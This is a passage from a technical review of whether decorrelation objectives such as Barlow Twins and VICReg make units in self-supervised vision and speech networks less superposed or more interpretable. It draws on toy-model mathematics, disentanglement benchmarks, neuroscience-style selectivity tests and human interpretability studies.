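Mikulasch and Zenke tested the theorem on rendered scenes of an object under a coloured spotlight, using two sets of image pairs. In one set, the object's position, rotation and hue had a correlation of about 0.9 between the two images, while the lighting and background were unrelated. In the other, the lighting and background were correlated and the object's properties were not. The table shows how well a linear probe could read each property from a ten-unit embedding, measured by R². The version of the objective shown here prevents collapse with the embedding's covariance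 matrix, which makes it the closest to VICReg.

| Property | Object correlated | Surroundings correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Object position | 0.97 to 0.98 | about 0 |
| Object rotation | 0.91 to 0.94 | about 0 |
| Object hue | 0.86 | about 0 |
| Spotlight position | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Spotlight hue | about 0 | 0.57 |
| Background hue | about 0 | 0.99 |

The encoder and loss were the same in both columns, but object hue was signal in one and nuisance in the other. The choice of pairs therefore almost entirely determined whether the network kept the object or its surroundings.

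The term that prevents collapse also somewhat influenced what the embedding retained. When Mikulasch and Zenke replaced the covariance-based term with one that estimates how the spread of the embeddings changes, without assuming a Gaussian distribution, recovery of spotlight hue rose from 0.57 to 0.94. But the embedding also retained some nuisance information, including object hue (0.43) and one coordinate of the object's position (0.64). Nonlinear probes found more nuisance information than linear ones, so an R² near zero doesn't prove that the network has discarded a property.

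### How much the redundancy term contributes

The redundancy term and the augmentations have effects of similar size on ImageNet accuracy. Removing the term lowered Barlow Twins' accuracy by 14 points in the ablation by Zbontar and colleagues, while removing colour changes lowered BYOL's by 9 points and SimCLR's by 22. The augmentations largely determine how properties rank by agreement between views of the same image, whereas the redundancy term makes the network also represent lower-ranked properties instead of encoding the top one repeatedly. Other ways of preventing collapse, such as pushing different images apart, have a similar effect to the redundancy term.

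The data and the architecture also affect the ranking. A unit can't represent a property that never varies in the training images, such as colour in a set of black-and-white photographs, no matter how well the views agree on it. Many properties have almost perfect agreement between views, and the architecture and the course of training determine which of these the network learns.

The redundancy term therefore probably affects how many concepts a network keeps more than which ones it keeps. A direct test would vary the weight of the correlation penalty while holding the views fixed, and measure shape, size and colour separately. Neither Morningstar and colleagues nor Zini and colleagues did this, so the penalty's effect on any particular concept remains uncertain.

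## Whether decorrelation reduces superposition

If the redundancy term makes a network keep more concepts, the network has to fit them into the same number of units, which it can do through superposition. It is hard to tell whether a correlation penalty encourages superposition in a real network, because the network's features are unknown. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

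### The toy model

Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m units, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is wᵢ, the direction of feature i. The network reads the feature back as x′ᵢ by projecting h onto wᵢ, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error in feature i.

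Shi and colleagues show why sparsity matters with an example of two features and one unit. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the unit stores only the first feature, the readout misses the second whenever it is present, so the expected error is p. If the unit stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, the readout fails only when both are present, because they cancel and both seem absent. The expected error is then 2p². At p = 0.05 that is 0.005, a tenth of the error from storing one feature, and storing both is better for any p below one half.

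This works only because of the ReLU. Without it, the network never gains by storing more features than it has units, so it keeps the m most important ones. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with the ReLU either drops a feature, gives it its own dimension, or makes it share a dimension with other features, with sharp transitions between these outcomes. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) made part of this rigorous by proving upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error that are tight for very sparse features.

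With five features and two units, the network trained on dense data represents only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions. When the features are equally important and each is present in 5% of inputs, it represents all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

### Five features in two uncorrelated units

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If each has length 1, the two units respond to the features A to E as follows:

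| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.951 | 0.588 | −0.588 | −0.951 |

This table is the matrix W. The product WWᵀ has one row and one column per unit. When the features are independent and have equal variance σ², the covariance matrix of the units is σ²WWᵀ, so a redundancy objective penalises the off-diagonal entries of WWᵀ. The product WᵀW has one row and one column per feature. Its off-diagonal entry wᵢ·wⱼ is how much feature j at full strength shifts the reading of feature i, so these entries measure interference.

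For the pentagon,

WWᵀ = 2.5 I

Shi and colleagues use the pentagon to illustrate a lower limit on the total overlap between directions. The following argument about redundancy objectives is not in their survey or in the work of Elhage and colleagues. The pentagon's two units have equal variance and zero correlation. If the features keep their values from one view to the other, standardising the units makes the cross-correlation matrix the identity, and the Barlow Twins loss is zero. All three VICReg terms are also zero if the embedding's scale is large enough to satisfy the variance term.

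Yet the superposition is strong. Each feature has an overlap of 0.309 with two others and −0.809 with the remaining two, and the squares of these four overlaps sum to 1.5. Unit 1 responds to all five features and unit 2 to four of them. The best linear probe for any feature explains only 40% of its variance.

The nonlinear readout does much better. When A alone is present at full strength, the five projections are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. Making the directions 20% longer and adding a bias of −0.447 removes the other two errors and makes the output for A exactly 1. Weaker values of A come out too low, with 0.5 read as 0.28. Errors are larger when more than one feature is present, but at a density of 5% only 2.3% of inputs contain more than one.

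This holds for any n ≥ 3 features, not just five, because n directions spaced evenly around a circle give WWᵀ = (n/2)I. Fifty features in two units would also have zero redundancy loss, but the squared interference per feature would rise to 24.

The decorrelation loss can also be positive when there is no superposition. For example, if two independent features with variances 4 and 1 lie in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the units' axes, the units have a correlation of 0.6 but the features don't interfere. Correlation between units is therefore a poor measure of superposition, although *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) uses it as a proxy in language models.

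There is still a real connection between the two matrices. Their squared entries have the same sum, for the same reason that linked the redundancy and contrastive criteria of Garrido and colleagues. In the pentagon, both sums are 12.5. So if the number of features and the lengths of their directions are fixed, spreading variance evenly over uncorrelated units does minimise the total overlap. Shi and colleagues give the minimum for n directions of length 1 in m dimensions:

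Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

The two sides are equal exactly when WWᵀ = (n/m)I. The minimum is 7.5 for the pentagon and zero when n = m. Decorrelation can therefore remove all interference between independent features if there is a unit for each of them, but when features outnumber units, it can only reduce the interference to the minimum.

### How features divide the capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define its capacity as

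Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes j = i. A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, and a feature in the pentagon has 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions. The pentagon reaches this limit, with 5 × 0.4 = 2, but so do two features in perpendicular directions with a capacity of 1 each. Having WWᵀ proportional to the identity guarantees only that the layer uses its full capacity, however many features divide it.

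To find out what determines the division, Scherlis and colleagues solved a small model exactly. Its task is to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, with fewer squaring units than features. At the optimum, each feature that shares dimensions would reduce the error equally if it got a little more capacity. The result depends on the features' kurtosis k, the average of x⁴ for a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. It is 3 for a Gaussian feature and higher for a sparse one. If k is 3 or less, every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. If k is higher, there is a threshold t such that:

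- a feature with importance above t gets a whole dimension
- a feature with importance below 2t/(k − 1) gets nothing
- features in between share dimensions

A feature that is absent from 95% of inputs, and otherwise uniformly distributed around zero, has a kurtosis of 36. At that kurtosis, features share dimensions if their importance is between about 6% and 100% of the threshold. A penalty on correlation between units doesn't change the features' kurtosis or importance, so in this account it doesn't directly affect how many features share dimensions.

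The account assumes a loss that rewards the network for every feature it can use. Redundancy objectives don't, and for a linear network they can discourage superposition. Suppose five independent features have correlations across views of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. If two units hold only the two most correlated features, their total agreement is 1.85. In the pentagon, each unit's agreement is a weighted average over the features it mixes, and the total is twice the average of all five correlations, or 1.70. The linear network therefore does better by dropping three features. If all five correlations were equal, the two totals would be the same. So the pentagon shows only that a redundancy objective permits superposition.

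Deep networks may be different, because the projector of Barlow Twins is a nonlinear readout of the representation. The loss pushes the projector's 8,192 outputs to be nearly uncorrelated, though they are computed from only 2,048 encoder units. The encoder could represent many sparse features in superposition, which the projector's ReLU layers would then separate. Alternatively, the network could compute many nonlinear functions of a few features, which needs no superposition. The loss doesn't determine which happens, but the first would make the encoder's units more polysemantic.

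Scherlis and colleagues also show that any arrangement that uses the full capacity splits into perpendicular groups of features, and that features interfere only with others in their group. The networks of Elhage and colleagues mostly form small groups, such as pairs and triangles, whereas the squaring model forms one large group. Small groups are easier to inspect, because suitably chosen axes give units that mix only a few features each. With one large group, every choice of axes gives units that mix many features.

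### Sharing by accident

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues describe how features can share a unit even when there are enough units for all of them. Their network resembles the toy model, with an added penalty on total activity. At the start of training, random weights spread each feature over all the units. The penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, while learning enlarges weights in proportion to their size. Each feature therefore ends up on the unit where it started strongest, which can be the same unit for more than one feature.

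In a network with m units, two features have a 1 in m chance of starting strongest on the same unit. If their weights there have the same sign, they interfere and one of them moves away. If the signs are opposite and the features never occur together, sharing the unit causes no error, so training does not separate them. With n features, this gives about n²/(4m) shared units, which is 64 for 256 features in 256 units and 4 for 256 features in 4,096 units. Simulations followed this trend. Sharing would probably be less common among features that often occur together, because it would then cause errors.

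A redundancy objective is most likely to help when sharing is accidental. If there are as many features as units, every shared unit leaves another one empty. VICReg penalises an empty unit because it has no variance, and the covariance term penalises filling it with a copy of another unit. If the features are also independent and have equal variance, the units can be uncorrelated with equal variance only if the feature directions are perpendicular. This would remove the overlap between features, but their directions might not line up with individual units, so the units could still be polysemantic.

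### More dimensions in use

When features outnumber units, one argument for an effect starts from informational collapse, which leaves an embedding varying in only a few directions. The number of those directions limits the capacity available to features, and a correlation penalty brings more of them into use. For five features, the minimum overlap falls quickly as dimensions are added:

| Dimensions in use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
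|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum total squared overlap | 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 0 |

*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) gives some support for the first step. Oursland trained a single layer on images of handwritten digits. The main term of the loss, which makes units compete to match each input, led to collapse when used alone. Adding a variance term kept units from going dead, and a decorrelation term kept them from duplicating one another. The resulting units resembled whole digits, and a linear probe on them reached 93.4% accuracy, against 90.3% for a standard sparse autoencoder, though the experiment had few trials. Oursland attributes the interpretable units to the competition, so the experiment shows that the two penalties keep units in use, but not that they reduce superposition.

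The second step, from more dimensions to less overlap, holds only if the number of features stays the same. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that when there were far more features to learn than units, doubling the units doubled the number of features the network learned, so the number of features per dimension did not change. Natural images presumably contain far more potential features than any encoder has units. If real networks behave like the toy model, preventing collapse lets them represent more features but leaves the superposition per dimension unchanged.

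### Penalising dependence after the projector

Another argument is that superposition can leave units dependent even when they are uncorrelated, and that a nonlinear projector could expose this dependence. The pentagon's two units are an example, because both are zero when no feature is present. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, with value +1 or −1, the squares of the two units have a correlation of 0.24. A covariance penalty applied to suitable nonlinear functions of the units would detect this, and under the conditions of Mialon and colleagues' theorem it would push the units towards independence.

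But such a penalty also acts on representations without superposition. Two perpendicular features rotated 45 degrees from the units' axes involve no superposition, yet the squares of their units have a correlation of 0.81. The penalty would therefore penalize this harmless rotation more than the pentagon.

Some superposed codes also incur no decorrelation penalty. For example, one unit might be positive for a dog and negative for a car, and another positive for a beach and negative for snow. If all four features are independent, so are the two units. This is a factorial code in Barlow's sense, so no penalty on relations between units can improve it, but it holds four features in two dimensions and both units are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to represent features in such opposite pairs across a wide range of sparsity.

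A Gaussian target like LeJEPA's would at least penalize these units, because a unit that is usually zero isn't Gaussian. But across the code as a whole, it might encourage units to mix features. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so a unit can approach the target by combining many sparse features. If each feature has a kurtosis of 36, an equally weighted sum of 100 independent features has a kurtosis of 3.33, close to the Gaussian value of 3. A deep encoder can also produce Gaussian outputs in other ways, so this is a possibility to check rather than a prediction.

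### Correlated features

The calculations so far mostly assume independent features, but features in real data are rarely independent. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks represent correlated features in perpendicular directions if there is room. With less room, the directions are close together, and with less still, the network stores only what the features share. Mutually exclusive features tend to end up in opposite directions.

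Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model on Wikipedia text. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, so the features were known but had realistic correlations. Interference between correlated words helped the model reconstruct its input. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so when their directions overlap, the presence of one helps to reconstruct the other. With 200 units, the directions of related words formed clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 units but returned when training also penalised large weights, and the twelve months formed a circle.

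The weight penalty has this effect because it is larger when the network uses a ReLU to filter out interference. That strategy needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared weights sum to roughly the number of features. They sum to only m when the network stores just the m directions in which the data vary most.

Exact decorrelation works against such clusters. If W is square and the features have covariance matrix Σ, the units have covariance WΣWᵀ. Setting this to the identity, as strict whitening does, forces

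WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

For "boat" and "water", again with a correlation of 0.5, two whitened units must place the directions 120 degrees apart, although two dimensions have room for perpendicular ones. Decorrelation creates unnecessary interference here, though a separately trained linear readout can still undo it because there are as many units as features. VICReg avoids the problem because its variance term sets only a minimum. The sum and difference units, with variances of 3 and 1, satisfy the variance and covariance terms and keep the directions perpendicular.

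Less interference doesn't always make a representation easier to interpret, either. *Spectral Superposition* distinguishes overlap that merely saves space from overlap that reflects how concepts are related. In its example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. The triangle captures the symmetry of the game, and the two games don't interfere. If the outcomes are treated as independent features, the three units in this example are also uncorrelated, so a redundancy objective would penalize this informative arrangement no more than the pentagon.

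Correlation may not be the right statistic for predicting which features get mixed. For sparse autoencoders, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that polysemanticity arises when features often occur together, whether or not they are correlated. Co-occurrence and correlation can differ widely. Two independent features that each appear in half of all images occur together in 25% of them, while two features that each appear in 1% of images, with a correlation of 0.5, occur together in only 0.5%.

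### Reading redundancy from the covariance spectrum

Coding theory gives a reason to think decorrelation could make networks harder to interpret. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a layer as a channel and examine the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal axes. When the eigenvalues fall off steeply, a few directions carry almost all the variance and the code is redundant. A slow fall-off means that the code is dense and uses the whole space.

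Redundancy protects information from noise. Suppose dropout silences a fifth of the units in each of ten layers. By Marshall and Kirchner's formulas, a code without redundancy keeps 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of its capacity, while an error-correcting code can keep 80%. As this would predict, more dropout generally produced steeper spectra in their experiments. This also fits Bereska and colleagues' finding that dropout lowers superposition.

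Marshall and Kirchner expect networks with a nearly optimal dense code to be very difficult to interpret, because such a code reuses each unit for many concepts. They also show that for some tasks, no efficient algorithm can decode the optimal code except in rare cases. Barlow Twins and VICReg push the spectrum of the embedding towards that of a dense code, and full decorrelation with equal variances would make it flat.

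A flat spectrum doesn't by itself make a code hard to read, though. The pentagon has two equal eigenvalues, but so does a layer that gives each of two features its own unit, because the spectrum measures how much of the space a code uses rather than how many features it holds. Most of the flattening may also stay in the projector, as it did in the SimCLR networks that Manna and colleagues examined. The coding argument is therefore a reason not to assume that less redundancy makes units more interpretable, but it doesn't show that redundancy objectives make them less interpretable.

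### Measuring the effect

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of superposition in a Barlow Twins or VICReg network. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closest, applying sparse autoencoders to a small self-supervised image network. That network was trained using a contrastive loss with non-negative outputs, so the result can't isolate the effect of a correlation penalty.

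The argument about usable dimensions would be fairly easy to test. One could train VICReg with and without its covariance term on the same views, count features with the sparse autoencoder measure of Bereska and colleagues, and estimate how many dimensions each representation uses. The dimension estimate is essential because their measure divides the feature count by the number of units, whether or not the representation uses that many dimensions. If the covariance term raised a 2,048-unit representation from 1,000 features in 500 dimensions to 2,000 features in 1,000, the measure would double from 0.49 to 0.98, even though there would still be two features per dimension used. If the argument is right, the covariance term should reduce the number of features per dimension used.

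One could test the argument about dependence by varying the projector while keeping the number of dimensions in use roughly constant. If a nonlinear random projector reduced superposition and a linear one didn't, higher-order dependence would be the likely reason. The test is easier in the toy model, where W is known and WᵀW gives the interference directly. Adding a covariance penalty on h should change little when the features are independent and equally sparse, since the pentagon already has zero penalty. Applying the penalty after a random nonlinear layer should disturb the pentagon but not opposite pairs.

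Either test would need several training runs per setting. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small models on each kind of data and compared the pattern of overlaps between runs. With uncorrelated inputs, the patterns had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.18, so chance largely determined which features overlapped. When the inputs were all correlated, the correlation between patterns was 0.80 to 0.92.

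## Measurements in vision and speech networks

There is more evidence on whether units in self-supervised networks correspond to properties that people can name. The cleanest tests use artificial images, because researchers know exactly which factors generated each one.

*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) compares Barlow Twins with other methods on five image collections. Negative-free methods are those that don't push different images apart, and disentanglement is the degree to which each unit depends on only one factor of the data. In dSprites, the simplest collection, each image shows a plain shape, and the factors are the shape's type, size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position.

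### A score for single units

The benchmark's main score is called MED, short for mutual information based entropy disentanglement. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Measure I(cᵢ, vⱼ), the information that unit i carries about factor j.
2. Divide by the total over all units. The result, Rᵢⱼ, is unit i's share of the information about factor j.
3. Rescale each unit's shares so that they add up to 1 over the K factors, which gives Pᵢⱼ, and compute Sᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ with logarithms to base K. Sᵢ is 1 if the unit informs about a single factor and 0 if it informs equally about all of them.
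4. Average Sᵢ over the units, giving more weight to units with larger shares, and multiply by 100.

In the dog example, the clean code has one unit for the dog and one for the setting, so both units get the top score and MED is 100. In the mixed code, u and v each carry half a bit about the dog and half a bit about the setting, so both units score 0 and MED is 0. A rotation that leaves the Barlow Twins loss at zero can therefore lower MED from 100 to 0, which makes MED a suitable test of whether concepts line up with units.

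Duplicate units don't lower a network's MED score. If 500 units all equal one factor and another 500 all equal a second factor, the score is still 100. MED therefore doesn't measure the redundancy that a redundancy objective minimises, and having few duplicates isn't enough for a network to score well.

A network with 1,000 units and five factors will probably have many units that mix factors or carry little information about any of them. Top-k MED assigns each unit to the factor it carries the most information about, keeps the k cleanest units for each factor, and computes MED on those alone. The benchmark uses k = 2 for three of the collections and k = 3 for Cars3D and CelebA. Picking the best units requires knowing the factors, so a high top-k score means that clean units exist, but not that someone could find them without labels.

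### Barlow Twins against methods without a correlation penalty

The self-supervised networks share a small convolutional design with 1,000 output units. The table lists MED first and top-k MED second, averaged over three runs. β-VAE is a generative model that compresses and rebuilds images, with training that further encourages its units to be independent. It has 10 units for MED (128 on CelebA) and 1,000 for top-k MED.

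| Method | dSprites | Shapes3D | Cars3D | SmallNORB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 6.0 / 21.7 | 6.4 / 20.0 | 5.6 / 23.8 | 6.1 / 24.5 | 4.2 / 5.7 |
| BYOL | 31.3 / 53.7 | 6.0 / 19.7 | 9.7 / 31.8 | 7.7 / 25.7 | 4.8 / 6.8 |
| SimSiam | 26.5 / 39.1 | 12.3 / 30.0 | 10.4 / 32.7 | 10.7 / 28.4 | 5.3 / 7.2 |
| MoCo | 4.2 / 16.1 | 6.1 / 18.1 | 8.6 / 26.6 | 4.9 / 17.9 | 5.8 / 7.9 |
| β-VAE | 32.6 / 16.6 | 52.5 / 19.2 | 29.0 / 29.2 | 24.4 / 15.8 | 3.3 / 4.5 |

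On dSprites, Barlow Twins does little better than an untrained network with 1,000 units, which scores 3.8. BYOL and SimSiam have no correlation penalty, yet they come close to β-VAE, a method designed to separate factors. In a test of ten selected BYOL units that changed one factor at a time, moving or resizing the shape affected only one or two units, while rotating it affected several. Orientation is a poorly defined factor, since a square looks the same after half a turn.

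The gap between Barlow Twins and BYOL depends heavily on the dataset. It disappears on Shapes3D, which shows a coloured object in a room, and is within about one point on CelebA, which contains celebrity faces. On SmallNORB, which contains photographs of toys, the gap is small for MED and within the variation between runs for top-k MED. BYOL has a clear advantage on both scores only on dSprites and on Cars3D, which contains computer-generated cars seen from many angles.

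These results are evidence against the idea that decorrelating the embedding is enough to disentangle factors in the representation. If it were, Barlow Twins should beat methods without a decorrelation penalty on most kinds of image. It beats BYOL only on Shapes3D, by less than the variation between runs, and never beats SimSiam.

These results don't establish that the penalty harms disentanglement. The comparison in the table that comes closest to fitting the theorem of Garrido and colleagues is between Barlow Twins and MoCo, a contrastive method. Barlow Twins scores higher than MoCo on dSprites, Shapes3D and SmallNORB, and lower on the other two datasets. The benchmark also doesn't compare decorrelated networks with correlated ones, because BYOL and SimSiam reach low correlations between units without a penalty, as Bardes and colleagues found in larger networks.

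The comparison also varies more than the loss. BYOL and SimSiam have an extra predictor network, and each method's projector follows its published code. BYOL's encoder used group normalisation, whereas the others used batch normalisation. The difference in normalisation explains little, because BYOL still scores 29.4 on dSprites with batch normalisation. Removing normalisation from the encoder lowers the score to 23.8, and normalising each image separately makes training fail. A design choice unrelated to redundancy can therefore change the score as much as the choice of method does.

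The augmentations may also help explain why every self-supervised method does so much worse than β-VAE on Shapes3D. Three of the dataset's six factors are hues, and training randomly recoloured about 30% of the views, which makes hue less useful for the training objective. This can't be the whole explanation, since random crops and flips also change an object's position, yet BYOL separates position well on dSprites.

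A follow-up study could train Barlow Twins with several values of λ, including zero, using the same views and projector, and compute MED for each. This would show whether the penalty makes factors more or less concentrated in single units.

### Speech: decorrelated but not separated

A speech recording also has factors that people can name, such as the speaker's identity and accent. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning of Speech Representation via Invariance and Redundancy Reduction*, Brima, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) trained Barlow Twins on spectrograms (plots of how sound energy is spread over frequency and time) of one-second clips. The encoder was a ResNet-50, as in the original image experiments. They describe the loss as acting on the same vector that they later scored, so the decorrelation can't have been confined to a discarded projector.

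After training, the cross-correlation matrix looked close to the identity. To check whether this had separated accent, identity and gender, Brima and colleagues used several scores, including these:

- The mutual information gap (MIG) takes the two units that know most about a factor and subtracts the runner-up's information from the leader's, as a share of the factor's entropy. It is 1 if one unit holds everything about the factor and no other unit holds any of it.
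- The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) does the same with how well each unit predicts the factor.
- Modularity looks at each unit instead, and is high if the unit's information is mostly about one factor.

| Network | MIG | SAP | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.659 |
| 128 units | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.664 |
| 2,048 units | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.691 |
| Trained on LibriSpeech-360 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.696 |

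The best MIG in any of Brima and colleagues' ten networks was 0.020, and the best SAP was 0.037. They conclude that redundancy reduction and invariance are not enough to separate the factors, and that training needs further constraints. However, a linear classifier on one of these networks recognised the speaker's gender 90% of the time on a separate set of speeches. As expected from the rotation argument, a probe found a property that no single unit represented cleanly.

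The 2022 benchmark found that MIG and SAP are biased against wide networks, where more units can score close to the best one. On Shapes3D, an untrained network with 10 units got a higher MIG than a trained BYOL network with 1,000. But this bias can't explain the speech results, because the network with only 16 units also had a MIG of 0.004. A redundancy objective should even have an advantage on these scores, since it discourages duplicate units, which shrink the gap between the best unit and the second best.

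A modularity of around 0.7 is a weak result because, with three factors, a unit gets that score if it carries about 55% as much information about each of the other two factors as about its main one. Modularity also tends to give different results from other disentanglement scores.

The choice of factors also makes a perfect result on this measure impossible for any training method. Each speaker has one gender, so a unit that encodes only gender also narrows down the speaker's identity, and it gives exactly as much information about identity as about gender.

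Batch size is another limitation. Brima and colleagues used batches of 64 clips. For their 2,048-unit network, the bound of Garrido and colleagues then implies a typical correlation of at least 0.12, so that network was never close to full decorrelation. The limit doesn't apply to the 16-unit network, which did no better.

Brima and colleagues compared embedding sizes and training sets, but did not measure disentanglement under any other loss. Their study shows that a correlation matrix can be nearly diagonal even when the factors are badly separated. It is unknown whether a contrastive loss would have separated them better or worse on the same recordings.

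### Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words

The most encouraging evidence comes from neuroscience. The human visual system has regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) looked for similar units in a Barlow Twins network with an AlexNet encoder, trained on ImageNet without labels.

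The study looked for category-selective units using the procedure brain researchers use to find category-selective regions. The network processed 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, plus 144 scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective if its average response to faces was significantly higher than its average response to each other group, tested separately. The test was repeated for bodies, scenes and words in every layer.

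Selective units appeared throughout the encoder and became more common in later layers. In fc6, the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of the four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained AlexNet. The trained network's preferences carried over to a second set of 400 colour images, while the untrained network's preferences were weaker and did not.

A Barlow Twins network develops units with recognisable preferences, and training produces most of the effect. The correlation penalty probably isn't responsible, because Prince and colleagues also found selective units for all four categories in an AlexNet trained with a contrastive loss, although fewer for bodies, and in one trained with ImageNet labels. These networks differed in more than the loss. For example, the contrastive one had a 128-unit embedding and five views per image, so differences in the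 number of selective units are weak evidence about the effect of reducing redundancy.

*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports selectivity in networks trained to predict the activity of human brain regions from images. The networks mostly kept their selectivity for the category a region responds to most, even when the training images contained no examples of it. A "face unit" may therefore respond to some general visual structure that faces share with other things.

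Prince and colleagues also tested whether the selective units affect the network's performance. They trained a linear classifier on the encoder's last layer to recognise the ImageNet classes, then set all face-selective units to zero and measured the drop in accuracy for each class. The ten classes with the largest drops lost 53.2 points on average, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the classifier's top five guesses. Setting the scene-selective units to zero instead raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. Setting random groups of the same number of units to zero produced no such pattern.

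Silencing the face units most hurt recognition of several dog breeds and of objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Silencing the word units hurt recognition of insects, padlocks and book jackets. The two groups of units thus have distinct roles, but broader ones than their names suggest. Prince and colleagues suggest that the word units may matter for insects because ImageNet contains little text, or because thin-lined objects and letters share visual structure.

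A selectivity test is much easier to pass than a test for a single meaning. Suppose researchers compare 288 photographs of dogs with 288 without dogs, and half of each group was taken indoors. The mixed unit u from the dog example averages 0.71 for the dogs and −0.71 for the rest, which gives a test statistic of t = 24. This is well above the average of 13.4 for selective units in fc6, even though u depends equally on the setting and the dog. The 35.7% is therefore an upper estimate of how many fc6 units represent one of these categories without mixing it with something else.

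The classifier's weights give a rough indication of how concentrated the concepts are. Prince and colleagues penalised large weights so that each class would draw on few units. About 85% of the weights ended up near zero, while accuracy fell by only about 1 point. The layer has 4,096 units, so an average class still used about 600 of them, far more than one unit per concept. Refitting the classifier after a random rotation of the layer, like the one Bau and colleagues applied to their AlexNet, would show how much of this sparsity depends on the network's own axes.

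Prince and colleagues argue that the axes do matter, because a ReLU passes only positive activations to the next layer, so a rotation would change which information gets through. This supports the explanation that units get their meaning from the architecture rather than the correlation penalty. Some later losses also build in this non-negativity.

### Tests that cover many concepts

Four categories are a small sample of what a network might represent, and the network dissection test of Bau and colleagues covers far more. They also applied it to the self-supervised networks of 2017 and found many units that detected textures but relatively few that detected objects. They suggested that training without labels was much less effective at producing interpretable concepts.

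*UniMoCo* (2021) contradicts that conclusion with dissection results for the last convolutional stage of a ResNet-50. A contrastive network trained without labels had more concept detectors than a network trained with the usual supervised loss. A version of the contrastive method that also used all the labels had the most. So the kind of training does affect how many units match a concept, and labels aren't necessary for a high count. None of these networks was trained with a redundancy objective.

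Dissection also labels each unit with only its best-matching concept. A unit that detects both cats and cars counts once, just like a unit that detects only cats, so the number of detectors doesn't measure how many units are monosemantic.

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, did include Barlow Twins. Their probe runs in the opposite direction from an ordinary one:

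1. Sort the images into 1,000 clusters with similar representations.
2. Label every image with many concepts, including objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly by means of existing classifiers.
3. Train a linear model to predict an image's cluster from its concepts.

If the prediction works well, the network groups images in ways that people could describe. The method can also detect combinations of concepts. A network might put red apples in their own cluster without having a direction for "red", and a linear probe for redness would miss that cluster. In one case, two clusters both contained French horns, and the difference between them became predictable only after Laina and colleagues added concepts such as "person".

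Laina and colleagues scored released networks by the information shared between concepts and the networks' clusters, normalised to a maximum of 100. Among ResNet-50 encoders with long training, Barlow Twins scored 69.4, BYOL 70.5 and MoCo v3, which is contrastive, 71.5. A network trained with labels scored 83.2. The self-supervised scores are close together, and the networks' training recipes differed in more than the loss. By this measure, a redundancy objective does not make a network's groupings unusually easy to describe.

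But the score can't test single units, because the clusters depend only on distances between representations, and a rotation leaves those distances unchanged. The clean and the mixed code in the dog example produce the same four clusters, one for each kind of photograph, so they would get the same score.

### Asking people

Tests with human participants don't require a list of concepts. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The participants saw two new images and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units from various layers of nine networks.

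Accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, with few significant differences, although their ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, did at least as well as the newest. The networks differed in size, architecture, training data and robustness to adversarial images. Some were trained to match images with captions, but none were trained with Barlow Twins or VICReg.

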